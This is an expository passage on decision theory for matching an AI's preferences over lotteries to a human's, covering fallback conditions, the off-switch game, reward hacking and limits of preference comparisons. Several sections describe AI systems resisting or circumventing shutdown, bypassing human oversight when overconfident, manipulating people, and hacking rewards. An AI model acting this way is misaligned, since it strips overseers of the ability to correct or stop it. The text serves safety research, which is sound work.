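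The diffidence theorem is the corresponding result in economics when outcomes are amounts of money and the fallback is the agent's current wealth. Gollier and Kimball (2018) use it in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk* to show that, when initial wealth is known, several consequences of greater risk aversion depend on different properties of the utility function.

An AI can meet the fallback condition at one level of wealth and fail it at another. The logarithmic AI from the previous section failed the safe-option condition for a human with utility √x, but with $30 as the only fallback, it meets the fallback condition with λ at about 0.35. The safe-option condition requires the fallback condition to hold for every sure outcome, though λ can differ between outcomes.

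### Agreeing exactly on when to fall back

The two-way fallback condition is much stronger. If both agents maximise expected utility, and the human finds some outcomes better than the fallback and some worse, the condition implies that the two agents have the same preferences over all lotteries.

The proof applies the characterisation twice. Since the human's preference for the fallback implies the AI's, v(x) ≤ λu(x) for some λ ≥ 0. Since the AI's implies the human's, u(x) ≤ μv(x) for some μ ≥ 0. Together these give

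u(x) ≤ μv(x) ≤ μλu(x) for every x.

For an outcome better than the fallback, u(x) is positive, so μλ is at least 1. For a worse outcome, u(x) is negative, so μλ is at most 1. Therefore μλ = 1, and all three quantities in the chain are equal. The AI's utility is λ times the human's, and λ is positive, so the two rank every pair of lotteries identically.

Comparisons with the fallback can therefore reveal preferences between outcomes that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a patient finds shutdown exactly as good as either of two gambles: an even chance of cure or harm, or a two-thirds chance of minor help and a one-third chance of harm. If shutdown has utility 0 and harm has utility −10, a cure has utility 10 and minor help has utility 5. An AI that switches to the fallback at the same probabilities must also prefer a cure to minor help and value it twice as much.

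Both kinds of outcome are necessary. The dollar-counting AI could meet the two-way condition with a $0 fallback and still disagree with the human about other gambles, because no losses were possible. The result can also fail for agents who violate independence.

### The off-switch game

The ratio test requires the human's utilities, which people can rarely state. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can leave the decision to the human instead. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility zero. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

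A rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the expected value of U, which the robot gets by acting, or zero, which it gets by switching off. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being a cure (U = 10) and a 40% chance of being harmful (U = −10). Acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

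A robot that waits follows the human's choice between the action and the fallback without needing to know the utilities. If the action is itself a lottery, U is the human's expected utility for it, so the same argument applies. But the robot must treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If it thinks the human switches it off at random 30% of the time, waiting is worth 70% of 2, or 1.4, so it prefers to act.

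### When deferring stops working

Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action would cure or harm, and the robot assigns probability q to a cure. Waiting is now worth 10(q − e), acting is worth 10(2q − 1), and switching off is worth zero, so waiting is the best option when e < q < 1 − e. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, the robot waits when its probability of a cure is between 20% and 80%. Above 80% it acts without permission, and below 20% it switches itself off.

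Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula. They assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of utility U. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's permission depends more strongly on U. The second is the cost of being overruled by someone whose decisions have nothing to do with U. Their example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

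An overconfident robot can make the same calculation and bypass a human who should have the final say. Suppose its action is a cure 60% of the time, but it believes the figure is 95%. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, the robot acts alone and gets an average of 2, when waiting would have given 4. It also goes ahead in the 40% of cases where a well-informed human would have preferred shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's point that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this. The paper also conjectures that AIs will usually have settled goals instead of the uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile, though it acknowledges rival views, including that training could make an AI's acceptance of correction stable.

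Making the robot as uncertain as possible is not a solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) replaces shutdown with a status quo whose utility the AI must also learn. For example, suppose a customer-service worker plans to refund a customer immediately, and an AI recommends something else. If the worker is rational, the AI can always defer. If the worker sometimes misjudges which option is better, the AI will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the worker's utilities. An AI that predicts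 a single value for each option will bypass the worker whenever it predicts that its recommendation is better.

They also object to an earlier version of the game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), because its irrational human deliberately chooses the worse option. People who make mistakes are rarely that consistent, and a robot that knew it faced such a person could do the opposite of what the person chose.

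The game also assumes that asking the human does not reduce utility. If the robot in the treatment example is 99% sure of a cure and the human never errs, waiting adds only 0.1 to expected utility, so the robot acts alone if asking reduces utility by more than that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for oversight, and describes cases in which a human who lacks the AI's information shuts down a good proposal.

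Even if the human is rational and the proposal can be communicated freely, that may not be enough when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth zero.

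| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Whether this AI meets the fallback condition depends on whose information we use to define the lottery. Given what the AI knows, running legacy code gives an even chance of 3 or −1, which the human would accept. But someone who also knew that the computer ran version 2.0 would prefer to do nothing. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

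An AI can also meet a fallback condition without obeying anyone. *Human Control* (2023) defines a policy as shutdown aligned if, roughly, it shuts down when the human's underlying values favour shutdown. In one of its examples, the AI manipulates the human and disobeys instructions, but still works out those values and shuts down when they favour it.

Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

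### Fallbacks that are themselves risky

If shutting down has uncertain results, the fallback is a lottery, and we can set its expected utility to zero for both agents. Both theorems still hold because their proofs never require the fallback to be certain. If the human prefers some of the fallback's possible outcomes to others, at least one must be better than the fallback as a whole and at least one worse. So if the AI and the human agree exactly on when to choose such a fallback, they must agree fully.

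An AI that passes when the fallback's outcome is certain can fail when that outcome is uncertain. Suppose that when the AI in the treatment example shuts down, another doctor takes over and has a 20% chance of curing the patient, who otherwise stays the same. On the original scales, shutdown is worth 2 to the human but 0.2 to the cautious AI, which places little value on a cure. A treatment with a 30% chance of minor help, and no effect otherwise, is worth 1.5 to each of them. The human prefers shutdown, but the AI goes ahead with the treatment.

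Robotics research has measured how safe stopping is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses when a safety filter rejects a robot's next movement. In one comparison, holding still reduced the hazard rate from 0.269 without a filter to 0.036, but cut the success rate from 0.448 to 0.146. Retreating had success rates 0.28 to 0.30 higher than holding still, with no measurable difference in safety. The other two responses, which changed the robot's movements less than retreating did, were more hazardous.

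The best fallback also depends on the setting. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes that when an AI controlling a power grid has to be overridden, the grid should switch to rotating power cuts that exempt clinics and lifts. For traffic, it proposes fixed-time signals with regular pedestrian crossings. Cutting all power or turning off the traffic lights would be riskier. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in each. It also allows an AI to encourage its own shutdown if continuing would lead to catastrophe.

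*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives a robot four fallbacks to try in order when it has no acceptable action: brake, reverse to an earlier position, plan again, and ask a human to take control. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each one alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

Some guarantees require a fallback with no risk. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) proves that a method for switching between policies keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen level if the fallback never causes one. Its example of such a fallback is a classifier that lists every possible answer, so the list always contains the right one but gives the user no information.

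The way an AI reaches its fallback can also be dangerous. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI with the goal of pressing the shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and an AI with the goal of shutting down might do so by blowing up the world. The paper suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. Similarly, if a person counts only an orderly shutdown as the fallback, shutting down by causing a disaster is a different option, and the AI must not prefer it to the orderly one.

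## What agreement on some pairs implies for the rest

If an AI and a person prefer the fallback to exactly the same lotteries, they must also rank all other lotteries the same way, as long as some outcomes are better than the fallback and some are worse. Agreement on other sets of comparisons implies much less. An AI can rank every gamble for prizes up to $100 as a person does and still disagree greatly about how bad it would be to lose a house. Under expected utility, an exact test determines which other comparisons follow from the ones they agree on.

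### The cone of agreed differences

Suppose the human and the AI both weakly prefer p₁ to q₁, p₂ to q₂, and so on up to pₖ and qₖ. Write dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ for the difference between the probabilities in each pair. It lists how much more likely each outcome is under pᵢ than under qᵢ, and its entries sum to zero. An agent with utility function u weakly prefers p to q exactly when

Σ (p(x) − q(x))u(x) ≥ 0,

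so its ranking of two lotteries depends only on their difference.

The agreed differences generate a cone, the set of all sums λ₁d₁ + … + λₖdₖ with every λᵢ ≥ 0. If p − q is in the cone, both agents weakly prefer p to q, because we multiply each agreed inequality by its λᵢ and add the results. Conversely, if every expected-utility agent who accepts the agreed comparisons also weakly prefers p to q, then p − q is in the cone. This is Farkas' lemma again, with the utilities as the unknowns. When neither p − q nor q − p is in the cone, the comparison is open, because some utility function that fits all the agreed pairs ranks p strictly higher and another ranks q strictly higher. The human could have the first and the AI the second.

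Take the outcomes $0, $50 and $100. Suppose both agents prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but prefer an 80% chance of $100 to the sure $50. With the outcomes in that order, the differences are

d₁ = (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and d₂ = (0.2, −1, 0.8).

The sum of d₁ and d₂ is (−0.3, 0, 0.3), so both agents prefer $100 to $0, although neither was asked to compare them. Both also prefer a 50% chance of $50 to a 10% chance of $100, with $0 otherwise in each case, because the difference between these lotteries is (−0.4, 0.5, −0.1), which is d₁ + ½d₂. If the chance of $100 is 30% instead, the two agreed comparisons don't determine which lottery either agent prefers. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, an agent prefers the chance of $50 if its utility for $50 is above 0.6, and the agreed comparisons only place that utility between 0.5 and 0.8.

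With three outcomes, we can also draw this in a triangle. Each corner is a sure outcome, and each point inside is a lottery, closer to a corner the more likely that outcome is. For each agreed pair, we draw an arrow from the worse lottery to the better one, then slide the arrows, without turning them, until they all start at the same point. Two arrows enclose a wedge. If the arrow for a new pair points into the wedge, both agents prefer the lottery at its tip, and if it points into the opposite wedge, both prefer the lottery at its tail. Any other direction leaves the comparison open. New agreements can widen the wedge until it fills half the plane. Both agents are then indifferent along its edge, and no comparison remains open.

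If the list of agreed pairs is infinite, we have to add the cone's limit points. Suppose that, for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, both agents prefer a lottery giving $100 with probability 1 − 1/n, and nothing otherwise, to a sure $50. Both must then weakly prefer $100 to $50, because for large n the lottery is worth almost as much as a sure $100. But no sum of the agreed differences moves probability only from $50 to $100, because each difference also moves some probability to $0. The move from $50 to $100 is the limit of these differences as n grows, so it is in the closed cone. A finite list always generates a closed cone, so it has no limit points to add.

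*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) matches each preference relation that satisfies independence, complete or not, with its own convex cone of differences. The relation can be represented by a set of utility functions exactly when the cone is closed. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) likewise identifies the closed cone with unanimous agreement among utility functions.

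The test for strict preferences is almost the same. In *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, Lim and Strzalecki (2026) treat every recorded choice as strict, because an agent who is indifferent between everything fits any list of weak preferences. Their axiom, k-strong independence, requires that if p₁ ≻ q₁, …, pₖ₋₁ ≻ qₖ₋₁, and pₖ − qₖ is a nonnegative combination of the differences p₁ − q₁, …, pₖ₋₁ − qₖ₋₁, then pₖ ≻ qₖ. They prove that n choices fit expected utility exactly when the choices satisfy the axiom with k = n. If there are m outcomes and m is smaller than n, k = m is enough.

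Peter Fishburn published a test in 1975 for whether choices between lotteries fit expected utility. For each choice, the test subtracts the rejected lottery from the chosen one. The choices fit expected utility exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero. To compare a person with an AI, one can pool their choices and test the combined list. If it passes, a single utility function could explain both sets of answers. If each agent's own list passes but the combined list fails, their preferences differ, even if they were never asked the same question.

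### Extending agreement without independence

All of this relies on independence, which makes a preference between two lotteries depend only on the difference between them. If we know only that the agents' preferences are complete and transitive, agreement extends only along chains. In the example, both agents prefer an 80% chance of $100 to a sure $50, and the $50 to an even chance of $100, so they prefer the 80% chance to the even chance. They need not agree on any other pair. Under expected utility, they must also prefer an 80% chance of $50 to a 40% chance of $100, because the difference between these lotteries is 0.8 times d₁, the difference between the sure $50 and the even chance of $100. Without independence, either agent could have the opposite preference.

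Other axioms imply a little more agreement. Continuity extends it to the limits of agreed pairs. Betweenness places every mixture of two lotteries between them in the ranking, so agreement on a pair implies agreement on the order of all its mixtures. It implies nothing about lotteries off the line joining the two.

The usual wording of independence can also leave a conflict undetected, because it links a pair of lotteries only to mixtures of that same pair. Lim and Strzalecki describe data with two parallel pairs, both mixed from a third pair that was not asked about. Someone who answers the two pairs in opposite directions has not visibly broken the axiom, but no utility function fits both answers. The Allais paradox, the best-known violation of expected utility, has this form.

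### What different sets of pairs settle

Suppose the human and the AI agree only on sure outcomes. Number the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Each agreed difference moves probability from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁. To turn q into p by such moves, we have to move up from xᵢ the chance of something better than xᵢ under p, minus that chance under q. So p − q is in the cone exactly when, for every outcome, p gives at least as high a chance as q of something better. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. For example, a lottery with a 30% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $50 dominates one with a 20% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $50. When neither lottery dominates the other, agreement on sure outcomes doesn't determine whether the human and the AI rank the two lotteries the same way.

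Agreement on pairs where one lottery dominates the other therefore does not constrain attitudes to risk. The dollar-counting AI and the fourth-root AI rank all sure amounts as the human with utility √x does, so they agree with the human about every such pair, but they disagree about some other gambles. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that if incomplete preferences satisfy independence and continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is weakly preferred to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. For stochastic dominance over money, that set contains every utility function that rises with the amount.

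Much of the feedback that people give to AIs doesn't involve lotteries. For example, an annotator watches two clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that such comparisons reveal only ordinal information if annotators never make errors. If annotators choose at random in a known way, and pick the better clip more often when the difference is larger, the frequencies of their choices also reveal how much better one clip is than the other.

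With further assumptions, choices that involve no lotteries can determine preferences between lotteries. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person values a course of events by adding up a reward for each step, and judges a clip of it by the future they imagine following. Under these assumptions, the person's choices between clips determine their preferences between lotteries over infinitely long futures. Varying the lengths of clips partly replaces varying the probabilities in a gamble, because comparing three steps of one kind with one step of another shows how their rewards trade off. The method also works if the person is wrong about what will follow. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and a person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around prefers the clip in which the robot moves away from the treasure.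 Under the model, this choice reflects the person's estimate of the position reached, rather than a reward for moving the wrong way. But the result depends on rewards that add up, so it does not cover a person for whom each further step of the same kind is worth less than the last.

Let m be a lottery that gives every outcome some probability. If an AI and a human agree on all comparisons between m and the lotteries close to it, however small that region is, they agree on every pair of lotteries. This is because, for any p and q, adding a small enough multiple of p − q to m gives a lottery in that region, and an agent ranks it against m the same way it ranks p against q. For instance, suppose m gives equal chances of $0, $50 and $100, and a second lottery makes $50 one percentage point more likely and $0 and $100 half a point less likely each. An agent prefers the second lottery to m exactly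 when it prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The lotteries in this region have similar probabilities, but their stakes can be enormous. If one outcome is a catastrophe, m must include some chance of it, and the comparisons must include small changes in that chance.

Leaving outcomes out has the opposite effect. Suppose we know only that the agents agree on all lotteries over amounts from $0 to $100. Every agreed difference has a zero for each outcome outside this range, and so do all sums and limits of these differences. The agreement therefore doesn't settle a comparison that involves an outside outcome, unless both lotteries give that outcome the same probability, so that it cancels. An AI can have utility √x for every amount up to $100 and assign the loss of the person's home a utility of 9.9, so it prefers that loss to a sure $98. Another AI can have the same utility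 for money but assign the loss a utility of minus a billion and refuse almost any risk of it. Gambles over amounts up to $100 cannot distinguish these two AIs, however many a developer uses for testing or training.

We can infer the AI's other preferences if we assume a shape for its utility function. Suppose the utility of x dollars is xᵃ for some power a. Then indifference between $25 and an even chance of $100 shows that a is ½, and we can calculate the AI's preferences for a billion dollars. But the small gamble determines only a, so the calculation relies on the assumed formula, which might not hold at that scale.

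### A weaker condition than one-way agreement

As shown in the first section, one-way agreement on all pairs means that the AI either has the same preferences as the human or is indifferent between all lotteries. A weaker condition has the same result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite ways, though either may have a tie where the other has a strict preference. A policy is an AI's rule for choosing its actions. For lotteries, this condition implies one-way agreement if the human has any strict preference. When the human is indifferent between p and q, the difference p − q is a limit of differences that the human strictly prefers to no change. The AI never strictly objects to those differences, so it cannot strictly object to their limit.

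Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. If the AI may base its actions on everything that has happened so far, it can follow its best policy with some probability and its worst policy otherwise, and these mixtures work like standard lotteries. The proof is harder for policies that depend only on the current situation, because they can't always reproduce such mixtures. In a hallway, for example, a coin toss between "always go left" and "always go right" picks one direction for good, but an AI that acts only on its current position has to toss the coin again at every step. The result still holds for these policies. It also holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains a small open region of policies.

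The result fails for finite sets of policies, where two rankings can differ without ever being strictly opposed. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The owner's and robot's rankings of the eight possible sets of clean rooms are never strictly opposed, but they can be once lotteries are included. If the robot can choose between certainly cleaning the kitchen and a 60% chance of cleaning the attic, the owner prefers the kitchen and the robot prefers the gamble.

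Skalse and colleagues claim that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is another reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first, not equivalent to it and not constant. The claim fails when there are only two policies and the first reward function prefers one of them. A non-constant second function must either prefer the same policy, which makes it equivalent to the first, or prefer the other, which makes the pair hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

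### Counting the questions

Suppose there are n outcomes, and the human and the AI agree that b is the best and w the worst. Setting the utility of b to 1 and of w to 0 fixes the scale and leaves n − 2 unknown utilities. The utility of each remaining outcome is the probability of b at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a mixture of b and w. A question that asks for this probability is called a standard gamble. These n − 2 indifferences determine the whole utility function, so an AI that shares them with the human agrees with the human about every lottery. Fewer are not enough, because each indifference gives one linear equation and there are n − 2 unknowns.

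Finding an indifference takes several yes-or-no questions, and each answer halves the range in which the utility can lie. After six answers the range is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is within 1/128 of the true utility. With ten outcomes, 48 answers locate every utility to within 0.008.

Random questions are far less efficient. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes from a continuous range, then with probability one every possible set of answers fits expected utility, however many questions there are. Almost every new question contains amounts not asked about before, and the earlier answers leave the utilities of those amounts free. Either answer to the next random question would therefore fit, so the earlier answers never settle it.

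Experimenters round their amounts, but this makes little difference. Lim and Strzalecki checked choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, and found no violation of expected utility by any participant. They then added the requirement that more money is always better. With that requirement, 2,035 people had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them had committed one (taking each person's more frequent answer to a repeated question as their choice). So even if an AI matches a person on thousands of random gambles, expected utility alone does not imply that it will match on the next one. Any such prediction needs a further assumption, such as that utility rises with money or follows a simple formula.

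### When utilities nearly match

Measured utilities always contain some error. Suppose the human's utility function u and the AI's utility function v both run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and differ by at most ε for every outcome. If the human prefers lottery q to lottery p but the AI prefers p, how much higher can the human's expected utility be for q than for p?

The AI's expected utility for q is at least the human's minus ε, and its expected utility for p is at most the human's plus ε. Therefore

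Σ (q(x) − p(x))v(x) ≥ Σ (q(x) − p(x))u(x) − 2ε.

If the human's gap, the sum on the right, is larger than 2ε, the left side is positive and the AI also prefers q. The AI can therefore reverse the human's preference only when the gap is at most 2ε, and a single reversed choice leaves the human worse off by at most that amount. The bound cannot be lowered in general, because an AI that overvalues one sure outcome by ε and undervalues another by ε can reverse the human's preference between them when the gap is just below 2ε.

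Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their definition with a tolerance of this kind, so that a disagreement counts as hacking only when the true rewards differ by more than a set amount. An AI meets this relaxed requirement if its utilities are accurate to within half that amount.

The bound is reassuring when all the outcomes are of similar importance, but not when one of them is catastrophic. With ε at 0.005 and outcomes from $0 to $100, a reversed choice loses at most 1% of the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Now suppose a human with utility √x is indifferent between getting nothing and a lottery with a 1 in 100,001 chance of a catastrophe and $100 otherwise. Since $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 10, the catastrophe has utility −1,000,000. If we rescale so that the catastrophe is 0 and $100 is 1, then $0 is at 0.99999, and all the ordinary outcomes are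 in the top hundred-thousandth of the scale.

Even if the AI's utilities are accurate to within 0.00001 on this scale, 2ε is twice the gap between $0 and $100, so the bound doesn't rule out any mistake in ordinary choices. The AI could give $0 a utility of 1 and $99 a utility of 0.99999, and so prefer $0 to $99. To limit the loss to 1% of the gap between $0 and $100 again, the utilities would have to be accurate to one part in 20 million. Repeated halving would take 24 answers for each outcome instead of seven, and the last answer would require people to distinguish between chances of catastrophe that differ by less than one in a million.

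It is better to measure ordinary outcomes and catastrophes separately. The exact limit on a reversed gap is Σ |p(x) − q(x)| · |v(x) − u(x)|, so an error in one outcome's utility counts only in proportion to how much that outcome's probability differs between the two lotteries. Suppose gambles between $0 and $100 determine the ordinary utilities to within 0.1 on the original scale, and the catastrophe's utility is known only to within 100,000. If two options carry the same risk of catastrophe, a reversed choice loses at most 0.2 in utility, or 2% of the gap between $0 and $100. If their risks differ by one in a million, the error in the catastrophe's utility adds at most another 0.1.

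### Comparisons between language-model responses

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm that uses only these comparisons, however many it has, can always select the available model that the developer most prefers.

In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but the first cares more about one prompt and the second about the other. They answer every comparison between responses identically but want different models, so an algorithm that sees only their answers cannot satisfy both. In terms of the cone, each agreed difference improves the response to a single prompt. Switching from one model to the other improves the response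 to one prompt and worsens the response to the other, so it is not a sum of agreed improvements.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a model that corrects a dangerous medical error and a second model that is slightly better on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each. They also tracked 100 validation examples through a training run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on comparisons. Loss was higher at the end than at the start on 27% of the examples, so training improved the fit on some prompts while worsening it on others.

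Standard methods fill in the missing information by assuming that the more often people choose one response over another, the larger the difference in quality. But nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies can be the same even though the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the frequency can't be measured.

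As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They prove that with enough such data, an algorithm that fits these amounts always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the annotator. This is false for someone with utility √x, and the error grows with the sums involved. The payments were also hypothetical.

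The problem comes from which pairs people compare, although the paper's title attributes it to ordinal data. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives numerical utilities from ordinal comparisons alone, provided that they include lotteries. An annotator could say whether they would prefer a 1% chance of correcting the medical error or a certain correction of the spelling, and a few such answers would show how much more the medical correction matters. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as an alternative for future work. Lotteries between responses to the same prompt would not help, because the two developers in the proof also agree about those.

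Their dataset contains more than 25,000 such amounts from five annotators. The annotators reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than only picking a response. In the first of three experiments, they also chose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on the amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This experiment is the most direct evidence for the theorem's practical importance, because it judged both methods by the annotators' own choices between models.

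In the second experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters, trained on simulated preferences, got a 50% higher average reward when training used the amounts than when it used DPO. But the simulated amounts were exact differences in the reward used for scoring, so the experiment measures the benefit of perfect information rather than of people's estimates.

The gain was smaller in the third experiment, which used real annotators' amounts. Training on amounts and DPO favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the amount annotators would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse than DPO where the responses differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, training on amounts raised the win rate from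 3.8% to 5.9%.

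## People and machines that do not maximise expected utility

The rules for extending agreement from some lotteries to others depend on independence, which many people violate. The best-known violation is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Clatterbuck and colleagues present it with these lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
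|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Switching from A to B, or from C to D, exchanges an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The differences A − B and C − D are therefore equal, so an expected-utility agent who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

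Suppose an expected-utility AI chooses for a person with the usual preferences, who prefers A, the sure million, to B, and D to C. If the AI matches the preference for A, it must choose C over D, which the person doesn't want. If it matches the preference for D, it must choose B over A and gamble when the person wanted the sure million. Only the choice of B breaks the safe-option condition, because A is a sure outcome and neither C nor D is. To agree with the person on both pairs, the AI must violate independence, as the person does.

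Some researchers expect advanced AIs to satisfy independence anyway, because an agent who violates it may accept a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that such a series exists for violations of independence, but argues that this doesn't establish that advanced AIs will maximise expected utility, because nobody has found one for violations of continuity. The argument from trades is also about sequences of choices, so an AI could still copy a person's answers to single questions like Allais's.

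Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite experiments in which most people turn down gambles with higher average payoffs. These results are weaker evidence that people don't maximise expected utility, because a concave utility function for money can explain any one such refusal. No utility function can explain the Allais preferences, which researchers have also found in choices about health care.

### Certainty equivalents without independence

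The safe-option condition makes sense for agents who violate independence. *In search of a characterization of the preference for safety* (Cohen and Meilijson, 2011) studies it as a way to compare how strongly two such agents prefer safety.

Suppose outcomes are amounts of money, and the human and the AI both have complete and transitive preferences, rank sure outcomes the same way, and have a certainty equivalent for every lottery. Let cᴴ(p) and cᴬ(p) be the human's and the AI's certainty equivalents for a lottery p. The human weakly prefers a sure x to p exactly when x ≥ cᴴ(p), and the AI does exactly when x ≥ cᴬ(p). The first inequality implies the second for every x exactly when cᴬ(p) ≤ cᴴ(p). The safe-option condition therefore holds exactly when the AI's certainty equivalent for each lottery is no higher than the human's.

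This argument doesn't mix lotteries, so it doesn't need the independence axiom. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, defines "more risk averse" by comparing risk premiums. This gives the same relation because the premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, and the average is the same for both agents.

Under any theory that provides certainty equivalents, the two-way safe-option condition implies that the two agents have the same certainty equivalent for each lottery. Each agent ranks lotteries by their certainty equivalents, so the two agents agree about every pair.

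An expected-utility AI therefore cannot meet the two-way condition for a person with the Allais preferences, and if it meets the one-way condition, it must undervalue D. Suppose the person finds C exactly as good as a sure $200,000 and D exactly as good as a sure $300,000. The AI must find A at least as good as B, and therefore C at least as good as D. It values C at no more than a sure $200,000, so it values D at no more than that either. It would accept $250,000 in place of D, although the person would rather have D.

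Checking whether an AI's preferences over lotteries agree with a person's takes more work without the independence axiom. If an agent maximises expected utility, its whole ranking follows from one indifference for each intermediate outcome, between that outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Without independence, the certainty equivalents of some lotteries constrain those of others only as far as the agent's decision theory does.

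### Rank-dependent utility

*A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) describes two main families of theories that generalise expected utility but keep transitivity. One replaces probabilities with weights that depend on how the outcomes rank, and the other replaces independence with betweenness.

John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982. The agent has a utility function u and a weighting function g, which rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. To evaluate a lottery, number its outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's value is

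u(x₁) + g(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + g(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The formula counts the utility of the worst outcome in full, because the agent is certain to get at least that. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by g(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. If g(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, call an agent pessimistic if g(p) is never above p.

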